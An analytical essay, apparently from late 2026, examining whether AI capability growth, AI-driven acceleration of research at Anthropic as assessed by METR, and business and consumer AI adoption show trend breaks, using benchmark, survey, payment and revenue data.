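In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead interpret the fast growth as temporary. They fitted their S-curve for time horizons, discussed earlier, to 15 record-setting models, the newest from November 2025, and estimated that growth measured in hours had peaked on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve fits the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because their fitting method minimises this error and METR's does not. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are.

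They also propose a model with two parts:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r),

where h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Both b and r follow S-curves over time. The parts are multiplied, so good reasoning is worth more in a better base model. When one S-curve flattens just as the next begins to climb, their product can keep rising at a roughly exponential pace until the last one levels off. Ge and colleagues estimate that growth in base capability peaked in November 2024 and project that growth in reasoning would peak in June 2026. They agree with Epoch AI that reasoning drove the recent gains, but expect those gains to fade unless another breakthrough follows.

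Later results are strong evidence against the single S-curve. A curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is in June 2025. On METR's old tasks, the best models had horizons of about an hour and a half in April 2025 (o3) and 2.3 hours in August (GPT-5). The June horizon should lie between these, so the ceiling should be between 3 and 4.6 hours. Both models score higher on the new tasks, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of 4 to 7 hours.

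The main estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, well above that, though the lower end of its interval is not. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). That figure is noisy, but even half of it would exceed the ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, when horizons would be too long for METR's tasks to measure. By August, METR had not published a horizon for either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

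The ECI is a possible substitute, and it shows no plateau. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is more than 11 points above the June record. At roughly one doubling of the time horizon for every 5 points, that would be more than two further doublings. This conversion rate comes from older models and may no longer hold, but a forecast that growth would level off in mid-2026 now looks unlikely to be right.

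METR's more general objection to S-curves is that their early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, results from the following six months were enough to overturn the June 2025 inflection. An exponential trend is easier to estimate, but that does not make it more likely to continue.

### Beyond mathematics and programming

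The measures that sped up in 2024 lean towards mathematics and programming. Epoch AI points out that developers have deliberately worked to improve both, and that tasks a computer can check suit reinforcement learning well because it needs a clear signal of success. If the new training caused the speed-up, it should be smaller in work whose quality is hard to check.

Cybersecurity is only a limited test of this. It is a different field, and METR's tasks already include some of it alongside software engineering and machine learning. But many security tasks also have a clear result, such as whether an attack gained access. Faster progress in such tasks would show that the change reached beyond ordinary programming, but not that AI had also begun to improve faster at work that requires judgement.

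METR has found roughly exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly from field to field. This suggests that steady growth is widespread, but it doesn't show that the pace changed in those fields in 2024. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. A speed-up on automatic tests could therefore overstate the improvement in usable work.

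Data from real workplaces suggest the same. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to score them. He uses OpenAI's figures on the length of real research tasks that its AI completes with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

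Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply METR's growth rates directly to office work. But it covers only a few months of 2026, so it can't show whether performance on real work also began improving faster in 2024. It could have done so from a low base and still have fallen short of the forecasts two years later.

A better test would need a benchmark of hard-to-check work that includes models from well before and well after 2024. Epoch AI says its study was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that cover such a wide range of models, and it hopes to add some from other fields. Researchers could create such a test by having people grade old and new models on the same tasks without knowing which model wrote each answer. But some of the older models are already unavailable, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks.

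## Did a second speed-up begin in late 2025?

The evidence for a second speed-up comes mostly from Anthropic. On the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Some of that evidence comes from unreleased models. Analysts disagree about whether the scores show a single jump or a lasting speed-up, and about how much of the change came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

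### One new model, two slopes

In April 2026, Anthropic analysed how its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had changed the slope of the AECI. The later slope was 1.86 times the earlier one with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and 4.28 times with a break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026.

Invented scores can show how one new model could produce both numbers. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year and Opus 4.5 is exactly on it. Mythos Preview arrives 4.4 months later and scores 10.2 points higher. The old trend would have added 5.5 points, so the ratio of actual to expected gain is about 1.9. Now suppose that Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, scored half a point less than Opus 4.5. Measured from Opus 4.6, the gain is 10.7 points against an expected 2.5, and the ratio is 4.3. If Opus 4.6 had been on the old trend, the second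 ratio would have been 2.9.

The later break shortens the period in which the new model makes its gain, and it can make a weak predecessor the starting level. It also makes the ratio more sensitive to measurement error. An error of 1.8 points in Mythos Preview's score, which is typical for the public index, moves the ratio by 0.3 with the earlier break and by 0.7 with the later one.

Todd read the AECI chart in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 as showing about six months of progress in 2.2 months, a ratio of 2.7. He also reported that outside analysts thought Mythos Preview was on trend on the ECI. A commenter replied that both statements rest on the same AECI scores. Both can be true if Opus 4.6 trailed other companies' best models, because Mythos Preview would then have been a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the industry.

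### Anthropic's own estimates

The size of the ratio matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because the company counts a sustained doubling of the pace of progress as "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's published estimates have stayed just below a doubling.

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less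 than two".

According to Zvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 later put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the Haiku 5.5 system card put it at about 1.7.

We shouldn't read these numbers as a series, because they measure different things. The August statement compares the pace of Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. A slope ratio on the AECI compares the current pace of progress with the earlier pace, whatever caused the change. If a company doubled its pace by hiring more researchers, only the slope ratio would rise. If research were becoming harder, AI could double the pace compared with what it would have been without AI and still leave the index on its old trend.

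Anthropic's earlier evidence on the first question was weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a survey of staff who used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing, and partly because METR's own research had found that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

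### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November is the first detailed look at the question by outsiders. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a time commitment equal to about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

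The evaluators saw benchmark scores for internal models, and records of training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also saw internal surveys and the company's forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

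METR compared the growth of the AECI since October 2025 with its growth before then:

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

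The main estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains. The Indian Express adds that METR identified an unreleased model from 2022.

The second row of the table shows the uncertainty better than the interval in the first row does. That interval excludes an unchanged slope, but only for one way of analysing the data. Other ways give ratios as low as 1.1, which would hardly count as a break.

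The drop to 1.4 when METR includes other developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's scores may understate its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster. With a new slope of 29 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 if the old slope was 15, but 1.4 if it was really 21. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's own series is the better guide to real capability. The ratio would also fall if Anthropic had sped up and the other developers had not. For dating a change in the whole industry, 1.4 is therefore the more relevant number, and it is much weaker evidence of a break.

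METR also says its overall conclusion may overstate the acceleration because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may understate the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, because Anthropic may soon automate more of its research, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The newest scores are also the least reliable, because Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated.

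Readers can't assess most of this evidence because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and the details of possible bottlenecks. Zvi infers that METR's real case is stronger than the public one, which centres on the AECI because Anthropic allowed METR to discuss it. That is possible, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in a news story carried by NewsBreak, report some disagreements within METR's team.

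### A jump, a kink or a curve

Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year. A new model could add 7 points at once, after which the index would keep rising at the old rate. Or the index could start rising by 29 points a year, with no jump.

| Months since the change | Gain with a 7-point jump and slope 15 | Gain with slope 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.75 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
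| 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 18 | 29.5 | 43.5 |

After six months, both paths have gained exactly 14.5 points, so they can't be told apart by the latest score. After a year they are 7 points apart, roughly four times the typical error of a single ECI score.

Later estimates would also differ between the two paths. If the slope changed, the total gain since the change stays at 1.93 times what the old trend would have added. If there was only a jump, that ratio falls from 1.93 after six months to 1.47 after a year and 1.31 after eighteen months, because the same 7 points are spread over a longer period.

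Mythos Preview is the natural candidate for a jump at Anthropic. Reasoning models brought a similar jump in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The estimated ratio rose from about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to 1.9 in METR's report. If Mythos Preview were only a jump, the ratio should have fallen as newer models were added. This is the best public evidence for a change in slope, and it is consistent with Zvi's view that the internal models rule out a single step.

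It isn't conclusive, however. The newest internal models could represent a second jump, and a rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval. Model dates could also distort the slope. If models are released three months after training ends, dating the old models by release and the newest one by the end of training would make fifteen months of progress look like twelve.

A third possibility is that progress has been speeding up continuously. We would expect this if better models help to build the next ones faster, and those help even more. With a continuous speed-up, the series would have no exact break date. The table below shows what each shape implies if Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate in the past year. The last row assumes the pace was at its old level a year ago and has risen steadily since.

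| Shape | Pace now | Progress over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, old slope | 1.0 | 1.0 years' worth |
| Slope change | 1.9 | 1.9 years' worth |
| Steady acceleration | 2.8 | 3.7 years' worth |

All three shapes have the same average for the past year, but their predictions for the next year differ almost fourfold. The range METR considers unsurprising, from 1.3 to 3, includes the second and third shapes and comes fairly close to the first. Anthropic's threshold requires a sustained doubling, so a single jump would not meet it, even if it doubled the usual progress for one year.

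The public index provides a partial check on whether the wider industry sped up. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year, reaching about 162 in June 2026. If the industry's slope had doubled in October 2025, the record in June would have been about 9 points above this line. Claude Fable 5, which held the record that month, scored 162.5, almost exactly on the line. The line is fitted to data up to September 2026, so it may already include part of an acceleration, but probably not most of those 9 points.

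Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 7 points above the trend line, which equals half a year of progress at the trend rate. This could be the first public sign of the acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's internal models. But it is only one score, and the model stands out partly because it holds the record. The score also fits a jump in the second half of 2026 as well as it fits a change in slope. The public data therefore give little support for an industry-wide break in October 2025.

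### How much of the change did AI cause?

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's assessment, explains why METR did not expect to find a marked acceleration. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and progress depends on adding computing power, so a large acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but that alone does not rule out a larger staff, more computing power for experiments, or a few good ideas that came at about the same time.

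METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". This share can be converted into a multiplier and compared with Anthropic's threshold of 2. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The multiplier would be 2.1 if the pace has tripled and 1.2 if it has risen only by a factor of 1.3. METR's central figures therefore put AI's contribution below a doubling, but its range includes multipliers above 2. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" is compatible with METR's "about twice the old rate".

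The main public, direct evidence for the 80% figure is weak and comes from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree.

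If employees really did 12 times as much work and progress was only 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of their output would have sped up progress by about 16%. That is possible, since researchers also need computing power and time for their experiments to run. But it is equally possible that employees overestimated their gains several times over. The polls fit both explanations, so they are little help in estimating how much of the acceleration AI caused.

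In METR's interviews, researchers described a more modest role for AI, which they mostly used as an assistant. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw early signs that this could change soon.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the late-2025 speed-up. If so, Anthropic's progress may have sped up in October 2025, but the AI-driven part of the speed-up would have started later and grown during 2026.

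That makes a constant slope since October 2025 somewhat hard to explain. Suppose AI multiplied the pace by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. For the total to stay at 1.9, the combined factor from all other causes would have had to fall from about 1.6 to 1.1 just as AI's contribution grew. This could happen if a burst of non-AI progress was ending. A simpler explanation is that the total pace rose during the year and 1.9 is an average. That would also fit METR's remark that some growth rates have recently increased.

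### Expectations before the report and forecasts after it

Few forecasters had expected so much acceleration in 2026. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published a forecast less than three months before its reply to METR. Even with its most bullish member's model settings, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

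The group changed its mind within days of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, calculate that METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7 is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. All of the forecasters now expect what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecasts come from several methods:

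| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much AI speeds up research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the levels of automation reported by Anthropic | late 2027 |
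| Exponential extrapolation of staff's self-reported gains | mid-2028 |

These methods agree more closely than we would expect if they were independent. Two use Anthropic's own reports about its staff or its automation, and several assume that a recent trend will continue. The straight-line method, for instance, assumes that the recent pace will last, though not that it will accelerate further. If Anthropic's gain was a single jump followed by a return to the old slope, that pace has already ended and the forecast loses its basis. The full model also predicts slower progress if the group also assumes that AI's speed-up was only 1.2 in May, because this implies slower growth than the model usually produces.

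The size of the update depends on how much one trusts the 1.7 figure. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's forecast and would not have been surprising. METR calls its own figure highly uncertain, so someone with good reasons for the earlier forecasts should probably end up between them and METR's central estimate. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

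McCandlish, at Anthropic, reacted more cautiously than the AI Futures Project. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much. Zvi was surprised that others were surprised, because the AI companies had been saying similar things for months.

The most useful objection for sceptics concerns what the AECI measures. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks, and Lorica says it is unclear how far the findings extend to more complex work. Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with real research tasks at OpenAI also supports this objection, though it doesn't show how fast research was moving at Anthropic. Both findings could be true if AI speeds up the parts of research with a clear measure of success but not the rest.

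METR saw no shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more details, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Without a bottleneck, the acceleration could continue or grow. If progress turns out to be limited by researchers' judgement about messy problems, the AECI could keep rising at its new pace for some time before it showed the slowdown, because few of its tasks test that judgement.

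## When did adoption take off?

A more capable model affects the economy only once people use it. Adoption figures measure how many people or firms use AI, how intensively they use it, and how much they pay for it. These can change at very different rates. Ramp, a US company that issues corporate payment cards, publishes monthly figures on its customers' AI purchases. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the share of these firms paying for AI rose by one percentage point in October 2026, to 56.8%, and that their AI spending rose by 1.65%. The average price of a million tokens fell by 21% over the same month. If the spending and price figures cover the same purchases, the firms bought about 29% more tokens (1.0165/0.79).

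### Why an S-curve has no starting date

In the simplest model of how a technology spreads, people take it up after contact with those who already have it. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few non-users remain. If s is the share that has adopted, then ds/dt = r·s·(1 − s), and the solution is the logistic curve

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

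where t₀ is the date at which half have adopted and r sets the pace. The log-odds of adoption, ln[s/(1 − s)], equal r(t − t₀), which is a straight line. With r at 1 a year, the curve looks like this:

| Share that has adopted | Years from the halfway date | Current gain, points a year | Current growth rate, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | 1 | 99 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 9 | 90 |
| 50% | 0 | 25 | 50 |
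| 90% | +2.2 | 9 | 10 |

The curve has an inflection at 50%, where the gain in percentage points is largest. It has no starting date, because the share keeps shrinking as we go back in time but never reaches zero. Any threshold for "take-off" is therefore a convention, and an analyst who chooses 10% adoption will name a date 2.2 years (ln 9) before one who chooses 50% on the same curve. Analysts also commonly disagree about whether adoption is speeding up, because between 1% and 50% it speeds up in percentage points but slows down in percentage growth, as the last two columns show. A real trend break would appear as a step or a kink in the log-odds, so tests for one should use that scale.

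The formula assumes that everyone eventually adopts. If only 60% ever do, the inflection comes at 30%, and it is hard to tell from early data which ceiling is right. In June 2025, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos) reported that adoption among Ramp's customers seemed to be flattening after a ten-month rise. By December, adoption was 46.6%, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, and it has since risen by another ten percentage points.

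Kharazian made a similar call in October 2026, after a monthly gain of less than 0.7 points. "It feels like we're at the top of the S-curve," he wrote, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). The next month's gain was a full point. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the log-odds of Ramp's series rose by about 0.5 a year. An S-curve with that growth rate and a ceiling of 100% gains at most about one point a month, when it is near 50%. Recent gains therefore look like the middle of an S-curve, unless the ceiling is only slightly above today's level.

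### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and announced a million users five days later. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects the later weekly user figures, all of which come from OpenAI. The last column below converts them to approximate annual rates.

| Period | Weekly users, millions | Growth at an annual rate |
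|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 | 2.5-fold |
| August 2024 to March 2025 | 200 to 500 | 4.5-fold |
| March to October 2025 | 500 to 800 | 2.4-fold |
| October 2025 to August 2026 | 800 to 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Two months to autumn 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 3-fold |

ChatGPT's launch is the only sharp date in this record, but there is no earlier trend to compare it with because the product was new. The 100 million monthly users of January 2023 and the 100 million weekly users of November 2023 aren't comparable, because a monthly count includes people who did not return every week. Growth may still have been slow that year. Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* notes that in July 2023 the web-traffic firm Similarweb reported the first fall in visits. The number of weekly users grew fastest between August 2024 and March 2025.

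The evidence for the latest burst is a remark by Adam Fry, an OpenAI product lead, who told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* that the service had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days. The starting point is uncertain by about a month. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) appeared on 31 July, while IT之家 dates the milestone to the end of August. In early December OpenAI still reported "more than 1.2 billion", so either growth had slowed again or the company was waiting to announce its next round number. OpenAI decides when to publish and whom to count as active, and outsiders can't reconstruct weekly growth between announcements. According to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, the company had meant to reach a billion by the end of 2025.

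OpenAI's paying users have recently grown faster than its weekly users. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers and 9 million business seats in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying users in December, a rise of about 70%. Weekly users rose by about a third over the same period. Figures for earlier years, such as 15.5 million paying users at the end of 2024, are media estimates.

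### A false break in the Census survey

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. At first it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and 17.3% of firms answered yes.

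Most of the jump in adoption where the two series join comes from a change in the question's wording. Adoption appears to rise by 5.4 points in 20 months and then by 7.3 points in two months. Ramp quotes a Bureau document explaining that some firms had answered no to the earlier question because they did not see themselves as producers of goods or services, while others had not counted their use of AI for hiring or accounting.

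An analyst who needs one long series can splice the old and new questions together by adjusting the old values. On the old question, the log-odds rose from −3.03 to −2.20 in 20 months, or about 0.5 a year. The first reading on the new question is −1.56. The old trend would have added 0.08 between the two readings, so the change of wording would account for the other 0.55. Adding 0.55 to every old value turns 4.6% into 7.7% and 10% into 16.1%. On this adjusted series, adoption passed 10% in about July 2024, more than a year earlier than on the original. The date also depends on the splicing method. Adding a fixed 6.5 percentage points instead would turn 4.6% into 11.1% and put the 10% date before 2024, more than six months earlier still.

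A single correction also hides large differences between industries. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) finds that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Lawyers who use AI usually use it to produce their firm's service, whereas manufacturers may use it mainly in the office.

Splitting the series is safer. In the regression

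log-odds = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T),

D is 0 before the question changed at time T and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c absorbs the jump, whatever its size, and d measures any change in slope. Poleg takes the same approach in a chart that runs to August 2026 and shows the two wordings as separate series. However, c would also include any real jump in November 2025, and only data from firms that answered both questions at the same time could separate that from the effect of the new wording. Ramp reports that a Census economist opposed the new wording because the Bureau would lose its record of how adoption had grown since 2023.

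On the new question, adoption ranged between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). At the old pace of 0.5 a year, it would have risen from 17.3% in November to about 21% in early May. The survey therefore shows no sign that adoption sped up after the question changed.

The old question could also mislead in the other direction. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used it to argue that business adoption had stopped growing. It estimated an employment-weighted share of 11%, down one percentage point. A survey of workers that month found that AI use at work had just had its strongest quarter on record.

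### Why surveys and payment data disagree

That survey of workers is the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. It is one of several sources whose estimates of adoption around the end of 2025 differ widely.

| Source | What the share refers to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, new question | firms | 18% |
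| Census Bureau, new question | firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Ramp | its customers that pay for AI | 47% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | firms, weighted by employment | 78% |

Allen thinks the gaps arise mainly from differences in whom each survey samples. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ 56% of the workforce and use AI the most. The table's second row, from the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), allows a partial check. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure by 14 points, less than a quarter of the 60-point gap to the last row. The rest must come from other differences. The last survey asks senior executives, who may feel pressure to report AI use, while Census respondents may think only substantial use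 counts.

Ramp's customers are a selected group too. Inc. Russia points out that they use digital financial tools more than other firms, and that card payments don't show free tools or employees' personal subscriptions. Surveys of keen firms give even higher numbers. In The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of the alumni of a Goldman Sachs business programme use AI, but only 15% have fully integrated it into their core operations, a gap as wide as the range between the surveys.

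The sources differ much less in how fast adoption is growing than in how high it is. The log-odds of adoption rose by about 0.5 a year on the old Census question, by 0.4 among workers in the year to November 2025, and by 0.5 a year in Ramp's 2026 data. If the log-odds rise by 0.5 a year everywhere, the gap between 18% of firms and 47% of Ramp's customers equals 2.8 years of growth. The sources could all reflect one steady process at different stages, with no break in any of them. This comparison is rough because each slope is based on only two readings. Among workers, measuring from August 2024 instead of November 2024 lowers the slope to about 0.3.

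The series also begin at different times, which limits the breaks they can show. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) describes a jump in Ramp's series after ChatGPT's launch and a steady rise since. The Census questions began ten months after the launch and the household survey began 21 months after, so neither could have recorded that jump.

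There is less evidence on how intensively people use AI. In the household survey, 12% of workers used generative AI daily in November 2025, up from 9% a year earlier. The share who used it at work at all grew at almost the same rate, so daily users remained about 29% of all users. By this measure, the typical user was not using AI more often.

Token counts could show a change that such surveys miss, because software agents can work without a person. Stevens and Kharazian looked for agents that run around the clock in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026). If these agents made up a growing share of use, weekends should account for more of it. But Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Sunday's share of card payments is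 6.5%. This is good evidence that people still start most business use during working hours. It is weaker evidence of how much work each request sets off, since an agent that an employee starts on Tuesday morning may run for hours and still finish on Tuesday.

### Revenue and changing shares

Revenue is harder to inflate than a user count, but companies often publish it as a run rate. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews account of Anthropic's formula, which multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and adds 12 times a month of subscriptions. One unusual order of $100 million would add $1.3 billion to the run rate. Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing now allow the run rate to be checked against actual revenue. The table combines figures from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows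 revenue surge, massive losses* and *Anthropic revised S-1*, and two of the quarters are calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ million | Growth on previous quarter | At an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | | |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% | 4.7-fold |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% | 29-fold |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% | 36-fold |
| Q3 2026 | 16,960 | 47% | 4.6-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, revenue climbs steeply between two gentler stretches with nearly the same slope. This looks more like a one-time jump in level spread over half a year than a lasting change in the growth rate, though one quarter on either side is very little evidence. The burst does not show up in yearly figures. Revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024, 11.9-fold in 2025 and 12.3-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

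The slowdown probably began before the middle of the third quarter. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) dates that run rate to the end of July, which implies sales of about $5.4 billion for the month. August and September must then have averaged about $5.8 billion, only 7% more. Ramp's data fit this, since token spending rose 42% in July and was almost flat over the next two months.

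Whether the industry's revenue sped up is a separate question, because Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI and gaining share. Suppose two firms grow at continuous rates g₁ and g₂, and the first has a share s of their combined revenue. The total then grows at

G = s·g₁ + (1 − s)·g₂.

Even if each firm's growth rate stays constant, the combined growth rate G rises by s(1 − s)(g₁ − g₂)² a year, and it rises fastest when the firms are equal in size. Todd wrote when Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly equal revenue. He put Anthropic's growth at tenfold a year and OpenAI's at about 3.5-fold, which gives combined growth of √(10 × 3.5), or 5.9-fold, compared with the eightfold he found for early 2026. Changing shares therefore explain part of that speed-up, but Anthropic must also have grown faster than usual, as the filings confirm.

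Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold after overtaking OpenAI or slow towards its rival's rate. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, and OpenAI may have grown faster. OpenAI says its run rate rose by more than 70% that quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of a Financial Times report. Weighting the two firms' growth rates by their summer run rates of $65 billion and $40 billion gives combined revenue growth of about 56% in the quarter, or sixfold at an annual rate. That is between Todd's figures of 4.7-fold for 2025 and eightfold for early 2026. The estimate is rough because it mixes one firm's quarterly revenue with the other's run rate, and Axios warns that the two firms may measure revenue differently.

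When adoption took off matters to forecasters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue to the trends it uses to estimate when AI will automate coding. A forecast fitted to data from the first half of 2026 would assume a pace that had ended by August.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how widely AI has spread. Kharazian finds that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Those firms typically spend about $10,200 per employee a month, while the median firm spends $16.32. A few software companies that run more coding agents can change the revenue trend even if no new businesses adopt AI.

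Growth in a supplier's customer count can overstate growth in AI adoption. The share of Ramp's firms paying Anthropic rose 28 points in the year to October 2026, from 16.6% to 44.8%, while the share paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6%. The share paying for any AI rose by only about 12 points over nearly the same period, so most of Anthropic's new customers were probably already paying another supplier.

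## Is there a break yet in output, productivity or jobs?

Firms can spend more on AI without producing more per hour of work, so we can't infer from rising adoption whether economic growth has changed pace. US output per hour has grown somewhat faster since about the start of 2023, but chance could still explain the difference. Total employment shows no break. The clearest change is among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs whose tasks AI can partly do, and economists disagree about its cause.

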